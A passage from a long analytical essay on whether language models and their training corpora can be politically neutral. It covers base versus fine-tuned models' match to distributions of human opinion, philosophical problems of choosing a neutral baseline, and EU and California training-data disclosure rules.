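If neutrality means reproducing the distribution of people's views, these results favour base models, and later experiments mostly support the same conclusion. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that, on every task, fine-tuned models matched the target distribution less closely than their base models did. Most of the targets were distributions of human answers.

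In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a fine-tuned model, to choose A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. It chose A in all 200 trials. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B.

Jang and colleagues then compared base and fine-tuned models on five such targets. The average error, measured by total variation distance, was about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. On the 70/30 target, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than its base model (0.02 against 0.15), but in the Mistral and Qwen pairs the base model was more accurate. In OLMo 2, the average error grew at every stage of fine-tuning, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final one. A version of Qwen's base model given trillions more tokens of pretraining,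 mostly without instructions, was no worse than the original, so extra training in itself doesn't seem to cause the larger error.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to the direction in which each method measures error. Pretraining minimises the divergence D(q ‖ p), where q stands for the proportions in the text and p for the model's probabilities. This divergence becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to a view that occurs in the text. A common form of preference training minimises the divergence in the other direction, D(p ‖ q), where q now stands for the proportions in the preferred answers. If those answers were also split 70 to 30, a model that dropped the minority view completely would have a divergence of only 0.36.

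However, some of the base models' advantage may come from giving nearly even answers, which carry no information about the public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' survey answers are spread almost evenly across the options once the order of the options is averaged out. If the public is divided 70 to 30, an even split is off by 20 percentage points and a model that always gives the majority view is off by 30, so the even split scores better even though it doesn't show which side is larger.

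Hu and colleagues scored how closely models matched the distribution of human responses, with 0 for an even split and 100 for a perfect match. They tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey answers, moral choices and other human responses. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, so base models carry some information about what people think, but not much. The best fine-tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the team read the base models' answers from their token probabilities but asked the fine-tuned models to state percentages.

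Across 13 pairs of models, fine-tuning helped most on questions where people agreed, by up to 40 points, and did harm where they were most divided. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Opinion on the tax is more evenly divided, at 70 to 30, so it falls in the range where base models do better, although guessing a near-even split also does relatively well there.

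Standard fine-tuning makes a model's individual answers a worse sample of what people say, but the model still contains information about how people disagree. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 people with different backgrounds, its average error on US survey questions was 0.46. When they asked it to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, the error fell to 0.22. Other kinds of fine-tuning don't necessarily make the sample worse. The method in *Spectrum Tuning* matched or improved on the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons.

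Variety alone is weaker evidence in favor of base models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from the base version of Qwen3 14B fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average, compared with 3.6 for the fine-tuned version. The grouping depended on shared word pairs, so two answers that made the same point in different words could fall into separate groups.

Fine-tuning can also move some of the variety from across a model's answers to within each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the fine-tuned version mostly presented both sides, in answers about eleven times as long. On a smaller set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 tended to rate material that appeared only in the base model's answers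 as unhelpful. Adding a few example answers to the prompt also made the base model more likely to give both sides. Fine-tuning had moved the model from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a small model for the latter.

The third kind, steerability, remains difficult. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading fine-tuned models to predict a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's, every model's score fell. The largest drop, 9.9 points, was for groups defined by religious practice. The team chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

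### Hard cases

Suppose 60 per cent of the pages about the brain repeat the false belief that people use only a tenth of it. A model that mirrors those pages will give that false answer to six users in ten. An impartial model applies the same standard of evidence to the claim and its denial. Only the denial meets it, so the model rejects the claim and need not give it equal space. Overton pluralism gives a less clear result. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if significant parts of the population would agree with it, which could include a popular mistake. However, they also allow developers to add restrictions, and they warn against false balance.

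The opposite problem arises when a small minority is right. Most geologists in the 1930s rejected continental drift. A model that reproduced the distribution of views in their writing would rarely have defended the theory, and one that always chose the most likely continuation might never have defended it. An impartial model would have considered the evidence for the theory, but might still have reached the wrong conclusion, because it would have learned what counts as good evidence from the same geologists.

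A stereotype can be statistically accurate. If 90 per cent of a country's nurses are women, a model that refers to an unnamed nurse as "she" nine times in ten matches the workforce. That rate is a good forecast for a nurse picked at random, but it is no reason to rate a male applicant for a nursing job lower. An impartial model would judge him by the same standard it applies to women. The training text may also exaggerate the share of nurses who are women, in which case a model that matches the text will not match the workforce.

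Prisoners publish little, although other people write a great deal about them. If prisoners wrote 20 of 1,000 passages about prison conditions, a model that reproduced the distribution of views would take their point of view about 2 per cent of the time. Impartiality requires fair consideration of their views, because they are the people most affected. But a model with so few passages to learn from may describe those views poorly, and holding its answers to a standard of impartiality can't fully make up for the shortage.

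A prompt can also signal a side. After the heading of a taxpayers' league newsletter, a model reproduces the league's views rather than the distribution of views in the whole source. If a user asks for a campaign leaflet, steerable pluralism calls for taking the requested side, and impartiality requires only that the model would write an equally good leaflet for the other side. If the user only asks why the tax is so unfair, an impartial answer would question the premise. Tam warns that a fine-tuned model might infer a user's politics during a conversation and start to favour that side, so its balance could depend on having no information about the user.

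### Whether mirroring is itself a commitment

Someone has to choose whose views a model reproduces. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general assistant like ChatGPT, but don't name one. It could be everyone who writes online, the citizens of one country, or the model's users. A tax might be unpopular with people who write online but popular with the country's citizens. Using whatever text is available doesn't avoid the choice, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that inaction can't achieve neutrality.

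Weighting views by how often they appear is also a judgement, and it favours people who publish a lot. Elections count views too, but they give each voter one vote, and they decide what a government will do, not which side has the better argument. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model will produce common opinions more often even when they are harmful.

Impartiality still requires judgement, since somebody must choose the standard of evidence and decide which views deserve a hearing. But the points above undermine premise 3, according to which mirroring involves no choice.

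A defender can reply that describing a view isn't endorsing it. A pollster who reports that 70 per cent of people call a tax unfair hasn't called it unfair. This reply works for research simulation, where a social scientist uses a model to predict how a named group will answer a survey or to study what people write online. The scientist knows the source and reads the output as an estimate. A model that replaced unpleasant opinions with better ones would be less useful for this purpose, as were the models that predicted every Kenyan respondent would condemn wife-beating. Hu and colleagues still advise against relying on such simulations where errors could harm people.

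The reply fails when a user wants advice. If 70 per cent of writers think something is unfair and a base model samples "unfair", the user sees the verdict without the percentage or the source, and can't tell it from a recommendation. A model could instead describe the distribution by stating the percentage, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues asked it to. But even an accurate description may not answer the user's question. If 30 per cent of web pages recommended antibiotics for a cold, a model that mirrored them would recommend antibiotics to three patients in ten, although antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds.

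## Whether any baseline can be a neutral default

Developers who give up on the web as a neutral source might look for a better one, such as an encyclopedia or a corpus weighted to match a country's population. A general argument says that they will not find one:

1. Any baseline has to fix a population of texts or people, a weight for each member, and rules about what to leave out.
2. Reasonable people disagree about each of these choices.
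3. No procedure can settle their disagreement without assuming part of the answer.

The conclusion is that no baseline is neutral between all parties. A baseline could still be neutral between some of them.

### Objections to the premises

One way around premise 1 is to report each source separately, as linguists do with registers. A model could report how often newspapers, forums and encyclopedias each call a tax unfair. But a default is what a model writes when the user has not named a source, so it has to draw on some mixture. Even within one source, somebody has to choose whether to count pages or authors.

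Premise 2 matters more for some questions than for others. It can look exaggerated, since nobody argues that error messages deserve a share of the training text, and a dispute about baselines doesn't matter if every reasonable choice leads to the same result. Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in four differently filtered corpora, so for some policies it may make little difference which corpus a developer picks. But all four consist largely of English text from the web, and in the imaginary web of three sites, even the majority view on the tax depended on what one counted. Developers could find out which questions depend on the baseline by checking them against several.

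As for premise 3, people could vote on a baseline. Somebody would first have to decide who can vote and what goes on the ballot, and there may be no clear winner. Imagine three equally large groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Web crawl | Encyclopedia | Open-licence text |
| B | Encyclopedia | Open-licence text | Web crawl |
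| C | Open-licence text | Web crawl | Encyclopedia |

Two of the three groups prefer the crawl to the encyclopedia, two prefer the encyclopedia to open-licence text, and two prefer open-licence text to the crawl. If the groups vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

People often accept a procedure before they know whom it will favour, and may regard the result as legitimate even if they lose. That is a good reason to hold a vote, but a legitimate result need not be neutral, since even a fairly elected parliament takes sides.

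### Equal shares and the partition problem

Another procedure is to give every view an equal share unless there is a reason to favour one. In probability theory this is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It holds that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to expect one over another. The philosopher John Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* how the principle leads to contradictions.

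Keynes gives the example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. If we have no more reason to think the cover is red than to think it is some other colour, the principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total more than 1.

The same problem arises for a developer who wants to give equal space to each view on immigration, because each view's share depends on how the developer divides the views.

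| How the developer divides the views | Share for open borders | Share for some limits |
|---|---|---|
| For or against limits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Open, as now, closed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Open, looser than now, as now, tighter than now, closed | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Every row gives equal space to every view on its list. If the list divides one side into k positions and the other into m, the first side receives k / (k + m) of the space, so a movement could gain space just by splitting into factions.

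Dividing the views as finely as possible does not always solve this. It works for two fair coins, where there are four equally likely results rather than three (no heads, one head, two heads), but Norton points out that this is because the coins are known to be fair and the tosses independent. Colours have no finest division, because any range of them can be divided again. The size of a range also depends on how it is measured. Light with a wavelength of 400 to 500 nanometres takes up a third of the visible range by wavelength, but about 47 per cent by frequency.

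Political positions can have the same problem. Views on how many immigrants a country should admit each year might run from 10,000 to a million. If the developer spaces the positions evenly by number, half of them are above 505,000. If each position is instead a fixed percentage higher than the last, only about 15 per cent are.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known example of this kind. He asked how likely it is that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads the chances evenly over the line's angle, its distance from the centre, or the position of its midpoint. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

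Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret Bertrand's paradox. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving it. Roughly, one splits the question into several, and the other looks for grounds to give the original question a single answer. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as proof that equal probabilities can change when the outcomes are relabeled. On any of these readings, a developer needs something besides indifference to choose a list of views.

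Norton's own solution is to keep the idea that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to prefer one, but drop the assumption that probabilities can express this. Complete neutrality would support "some limits", "limits as now" and "closed borders" equally, although the first includes the other two. Probabilities can't do this, because the probability of "some limits" has to be at least the sum of the other two. A language model's forecasts are probabilities, and shares of a corpus add up in the same way, so neither can be neutral in Norton's sense.

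### The status quo as a baseline

A developer could also leave the existing proportions of text alone and count only changes to them as bias. Legal scholars have debated a similar idea since Cass Sunstein's article *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. Critics usually said the judges had been too activist. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein argued instead that the judges saw the market under the common law (the rules of property and contract that judges had developed) as part of nature, although law had created it. Because they used this market as the baseline, he argued, they treated redistributive regulation as a departure from neutrality.

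Human decisions shape a web crawl before anyone filters it, so it is a mistake to call the crawl natural and only the filter an intervention. The proportions of text in the crawl depend on the crawler's ranking, publishers' blocks and who can afford to run a website. If a newspaper's lawyers have had its articles removed from the crawl, a developer who pays to restore them is changing one product of human decisions into another.

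Sunstein's history is open to dispute. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), his reply to Bernstein, he conceded that the original article was "not a work of legal history", but maintained that the Court had used common-law baselines to question legislation. The point about baselines doesn't depend on whether it describes those judges accurately. But showing that people made the status quo does not show that it is unfair, or what should replace it. In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein wants public deliberation that doesn't treat the status quo as neutral, but people who deliberate about training text will still need some proportions to start from.

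There may also be more than one status quo. A 2022 post on the legal blog Balkinization discusses which baseline Justice Brett Kavanaugh was using when he claimed that the US Constitution is neutral on abortion. When the Supreme Court returned the issue to the states in 2022, it removed a right compared with the law of 2021, but restored the earlier position compared with the law of 1972, before the Court had recognised that right. A developer choosing a baseline could similarly use the web of 2019, before chatbot text was common, or the web of today.

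### Neutral compared with what

Political philosophers have asked whether a state can be neutral between different ideas of a good life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz discusses an argument that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline, and that there are always several baselines with no rational grounds for preferring one. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends this conclusion and retells Raz's example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia.

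Uruguay had no trade with either of the countries at war. Suppose it could have supplied a product that one of them lacked and the other had in plenty. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay would have had to start supplying that country to stay neutral. But most people would say that doing so during the war would have broken its neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what both sides could rationally expect when they went to war. Iwasa objects that rational expectations also vary with people's assumptions.

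Iwasa also recounts an example from Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children appeal to their father. If he refuses to intervene, or helps or hinders both equally, the older and stronger child will win. The father is neutral by one definition, but the younger child could reasonably call this unfair. A developer who keeps the proportions of text unchanged is in a similar position when one side of a dispute publishes far more than the other.

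In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten defends a more achievable kind of neutrality after rejecting two common definitions. Neutrality of intentions permits too much, because a government could establish the majority's religion just to strengthen its own authority, without judging that religion to be true. A ban on intentionally slanting a model has the same problem. Neutrality of effects requires that a policy make no way of life more successful than its rivals, "relative to an appropriate baseline". Hardly any policy meets this requirement, since even basic freedoms make it harder for unpopular ways of life to survive.

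Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives to each side. His example is a public field that any group may book for the sport of its choice. The rule treats softball and cricket equally, even if there are always too few cricketers for a game. A philanthropist can likewise give two projects equal sums without expecting equal results.

A developer could treat views equally in this sense by applying the same crawling and filtering rules to every page, but a group that publishes little would still be nearly absent from the model's output. Equal treatment also requires a measure of what each side receives. The philanthropist can count money, but a developer has to choose whether to count pages, words, authors or readers.

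Patten also replies to premise 3 by treating neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Patten's own reason for state neutrality is that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the life they value, so he sees no reason for the state to be neutral towards views that deny others that opportunity. On this view, no baseline is neutral between everyone, but neutrality doesn't require one that is. A developer who followed Patten would have to state the value behind their neutrality and which views it excludes.

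### Six candidates

Some baselines could be better than others even if none can be perfectly neutral. Six candidates can be compared on whether developers can specify them exactly, whether they avoid contested judgements, whether they stay stable over time, and what use they suit.

A raw crawl is easy to specify because a developer can name the crawl and the software that extracted the text. A completed crawl stays the same, although the next one will differ as sites appear, disappear or block the crawler. A raw crawl suits research on web text but is a poor default for an assistant because much of it is spam.

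Reweighting text to match a population works like weighting a survey:

weight = share of the population / share of the text

Text can be weighted so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a population. If rural residents are 20 per cent of a country but write 5 per cent of its text, each of their pages gets a weight of 4. This method requires knowing who wrote each page, which most pages don't reveal. It cannot represent a group that wrote nothing, and rural people who write online may disagree with neighbours who don't. Someone also has to choose which population the weights should match.

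Giving each viewpoint equal space is subject to the partition problem. It is most useful when all sides of a dispute agree on a short list of the positions, and it would be a bad way to choose text about settled facts.

Encyclopedic text looks more promising as a neutral baseline because Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to represent significant views fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. But much of the dispute over neutrality then becomes a dispute over which sources are reliable. There is also so little encyclopedic text that filling Olmo 3's main training run with only Wikipedia and Wikibooks would have taken about 1,600 passes over them.

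A corpus limited to open-licence text includes text based on its licence, regardless of the opinions it expresses. This makes the corpus the least dependent on contested judgements about content, but copyright law and authors' licensing decisions determine its proportions.

Finally, users or the public could choose the default. This suits an assistant that many people share, especially if they can change its settings. But developers cannot afford to pretrain a model for every user, so individual choices would have to take effect through fine-tuning or prompts. Users would also start with some default before choosing another. A public vote has the problems described above.

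| Candidate | Can developers specify it? | Does it avoid contested judgement? | Is it stable? | What does it suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | Yes | No, it depends on the crawler's ranking and on blocks | One crawl is, but a series is not | Research on web text |
| Text reweighted to a population | Partly, because authors are often unknown | No, someone chooses the population | Until the population changes | Estimating public opinion |
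| Equal space for each viewpoint | For one issue at a time | No, someone lists the viewpoints | Until new positions appear | Summaries of disputes with few sides |
| Encyclopedic text under a neutrality policy | Yes, with a dated copy | No, editors judge sources | The policy more than the articles | Factual questions |
| Open-licence text only | Mostly | Partly, because the rule ignores opinions | Mostly | Training without copyright disputes |
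| Choice by users or the public | Only once the procedure is fixed | No, someone designs the choice | No | Assistants with adjustable settings |

The easiest baselines to specify tend to suit a general assistant poorly. A developer could combine them, for example by mixing encyclopedic and crawled text, but would have to choose how much of each to use.

### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from arguments like these. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways of approximating it:

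- A model can refuse a political question, avoid it with related information, present all the reasonable views, or label its own answer as biased.
- A whole system can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's views, or disclose its general bias.
- Across all available systems, people can have a choice of models with different leanings.

They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None meets all five criteria. Refusal is safe, clear and fair, but it gives the user no information. Presenting every reasonable view is useful and fair, but it can overload readers or make weak claims look credible. The best-rated technique is to treat all users alike, which fails only on user control. Formally, it requires a model to give nearly the same answer whatever it knows about the user. A model that told every user a tax was unfair would meet this condition, so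 treating users alike does not guarantee that a model treats views equally.

An assistant that avoids taking a position can still make the status quo the default. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, the assistant could reply that schools currently receive 30 per cent. Fisher and colleagues note that some users may take this as an endorsement of the figure.

Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. If there is no neutral point, it is unclear what an approximation would be close to. Iwasa imagines two people who want a good in amounts of −4 and 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1, which is 5 away from each. But if a third person wants exactly 1, supplying that amount favours them, and no other amount is equally far from all three.

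By this measure, supplying 1,000 would be close to neutral, because the three distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999. Iwasa accepts this, although nobody wants that amount. If the example counts against neutrality, it counts at least as much against defining neutrality as equal distance. Developers can instead measure how often a model holds both sides to the same standard of evidence, which might be in nine cases out of ten or only in six. Once someone has specified such a measure, it makes sense to call a model approximately neutral, even if others would have preferred a different measure.

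### Local neutrality, conventions and reference points

Iwasa's example also shows that neutrality between two named parties on one question is sometimes possible. The campaigns of two candidates for office could agree on a set of questions and on how to judge the answers. A tester could then swap the candidates' names and comparable facts about them to see whether the model treats them differently. A third candidate might object to the test, and the result wouldn't show whether the model is neutral on taxes or immigration, but the two campaigns would have the comparison they asked for. Sadurski similarly argued that people can often confine a conflict to a particular matter, such as a law on obscene literature, without settling every disagreement about how to live.

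Another reply is that a baseline can be conventional without being arbitrary. Surveyors measure heights from sea level, a sensible choice because it is public, reasonably stable and useful for maps. Countries use slightly different reference levels, so a hill on a border can have two official heights. Developers could likewise agree on a dated corpus and a fixed set of prompts, and report every model's distance from that baseline.

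The comparison with sea level is imperfect in two ways. Changing the reference level moves all heights up or down by nearly the same amount, so the taller of two nearby mountains usually stays the taller one, whereas changing the corpus can reverse which verdict is in the majority. Also, nobody thinks a mountain should be at sea level, but people who hear that a model departs from a "neutral" baseline are likely to think it should move back.

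A base model can nevertheless serve as a reference point for measuring change, but whether a change is an improvement depends on a separate standard. Suppose again that fine-tuning lowers the probability of "unfair" from 70 to 50 per cent. In the three-site web, 78 per cent of verdicts were "unfair" when counted by authors and 46 per cent when counted by words. Fine-tuning therefore increased the model's error from 8 to 28 points if the standard is the count by authors, but reduced it from 24 to 4 points if the standard is the count by words.

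For this kind of comparison, the base model's answers have to depend on the content of the questions, but they do not need to be neutral. Bladon and Bent could have measured Qwen's shift towards China in the same way even if its base model had strongly favoured one side.

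## Dataset documentation and disclosure laws

Even if no corpus is a neutral default, developers can still disclose what a corpus contains and why they chose it. Users could then take a model's sources into account when judging its answers, and developers would have to defend their choices instead of calling them neutral. Researchers have designed formats for such documentation, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

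### What documentation covers

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for language datasets in 2018. In it, the compilers explain why they selected the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote them and in what situation, and who labelled them. The 1964 Brown Corpus manual already covered several of these points. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets of any kind. It is a longer list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep, including whether the compilers saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version.

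Without the raw data, outsiders cannot tell what cleaning removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist only because they had a version of the corpus built without it. They recommended documenting excluded text as well as included text. A description of the finished corpus would have shown that African American Language was rare in C4, but not that the blocklist had made it rarer.

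For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report 137 billion tokens of computer code in the cleaned pool and 409 billion in the training mix, so a reader can work out that the model trained on the code about three times. Neither law requires this much detail.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the mandatory form, which covers all training data, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

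Providers report the amount of text as a range, either under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. They name every large public dataset, defined as more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, and describe the smaller ones in general terms. If they ran their own crawler, they describe its behaviour and list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For commercially licensed data, providers only have to state that they have some and whether it is text, images or something else.

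If Ai2 completed the form for Olmo 3, it would tick the middle range, whose upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. It would name Common Crawl but would not have to list any domains from that archive, because providers must list only domains they crawled themselves. It would not have to name Wikipedia, which made up 0.04 per cent of the pool. A public code dataset with the same share as Olmo 3's code would be a borderline case, because code made up 1.5 per cent of the pool but 6.9 per cent of the mix.

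The 3 per cent rule also means that developers don't have to name most fine-tuning data. For example, Olmo 3's demonstrations are so much smaller than its pretraining text that another developer who reused both would not have to name the demonstrations, even though Ceron and colleagues found that the political content in them leans heavily to the left.

The European Commission states that the template does not require the "exact mix and composition of data sources", so providers can keep their source weights secret. A section on data processing covers publishers' opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which include quality filters. The Commission's reason is that providers' curation methods are commercially sensitive.

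The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether providers have completed the form properly, not whether a particular work was in the training data.

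### The first EU summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template without claiming to follow it. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. In the table, "transparency" means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" means that people can find and understand it.

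| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, used an optional field to explain that Bielik's data focuses on Polish and EU law and administration and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

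These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the text. Bria AI did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched more than six months before enforcement began and found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements.

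### California's AB 2013

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system released to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 topics a summary must cover and notes that nobody has officially defined how much detail is enough. The table compares the main requirements with the EU's.

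| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top domains in the provider's own crawl | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount | One of three ranges for text | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
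| Cleaning | Respect for opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Share of training given to each source | Not required | Not required |

AB 2013 comes closer than the EU template to covering quality filters, because it requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning. But a developer could satisfy the wording by writing that it removed low-quality text, without defining quality.

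According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. This description would fit most commercial assistants. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that such summaries don't let readers compare how different datasets might affect particular groups of people.

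Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over the state's law on disclosing AI training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. The company called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. California replies that the summaries the law requires are factual product information, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

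On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026), though one also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply (Popular AI).

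Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a ruling for xAI could undermine other states' AI transparency laws.

### Searching the text itself

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was still among the most opaque parts of AI development. Companies disclosed the least about how they acquire data and what its characteristics are (Orr).

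Outsiders can examine a public corpus directly instead of relying on its maker's description. Elazar and colleagues built a tool that counts and searches the text of very large corpora, and applied it to ten corpora. They argue that makers typically describe how they built a corpus without documenting its contents.

A list of sources would not reveal the duplicate documents, blank documents or repeated punctuation in a training corpus. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus made to reproduce LLaMA's training data, were duplicates. The Pile had 7,533 documents that contained only whitespace, and runs of ten question marks appeared about 9 million times in C4.

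Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training text. A match shows where the wording occurs, but the model may have learned the opinion expressed in the passage from many other pages.

Outside researchers also found child sexual abuse material in a public dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) recount in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. They support AB 2013 and point out that the public knows about this material only because outsiders could examine the dataset. This case is a stronger argument for open data than for the summaries AB 2013 requires, since a developer unaware of the material could not have mentioned it.

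### Whether disclosure helps

Readers can learn little about a dataset's slant from a list of its sources if filtering and deduplication can reverse the balance of views, as in the earlier examples of the forum posts and the wire story. Two developers could both write "Common Crawl" on the EU form even if only one of them had filtered or deduplicated the data.

When a disclosure names a public dataset, readers can look up any documentation the dataset has. Someone who sees DCLM on a list, for example, can find out that its quality filter used conversations with GPT-4 as examples of good text. A company's private crawl has no such public documentation. Orr notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and that outsiders don't know how these find and prioritize pages.

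Disclosure rules can also miss small but influential sources. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the added documents greatly changed the models' behaviour but made up only about 1 per cent of the pretraining text. A public dataset of that relative size would fall below the EU's threshold for naming. Even someone who knew the full corpus could not reliably predict a model's every opinion, as Pythia's stance on migration showed.

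Disclosure can also hurt developers. The risk of copyright suits gives them a reason to be vague, because publishers could use a detailed list of sources to decide whom to sue. xAI argues that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reply that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded companies can too. This answers complaints about the workload better than complaints about secrecy, because a team that already releases its data reveals nothing more by summarising it.

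Orr raises the more basic objection that knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why its makers included it. They often build datasets by trial and error and later describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides where they could have chosen differently. The curation rationale in a data statement is meant to supply the reasons, but it too may be written afterwards. A log of rejected filters and mixtures, kept during the work, would be better evidence. Penedo and colleagues' account of the deduplication methods they tried and abandoned for FineWeb comes close to one.

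Defenders of disclosure argue that documented data lets outsiders trace a slant to its source. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. That goes too far, because researchers regularly measure the political slant of closed models from their answers. They cannot, however, find out where the slant came from. Waight and colleagues could count state-scripted articles in an open Chinese corpus and train a model on them, but for GPT-3.5 they had only a correlation.

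Ceron and colleagues call on policymakers to enforce data transparency, because models' political stances correlate with those in their training text. Studying this correlation required access to the text itself rather than a summary.

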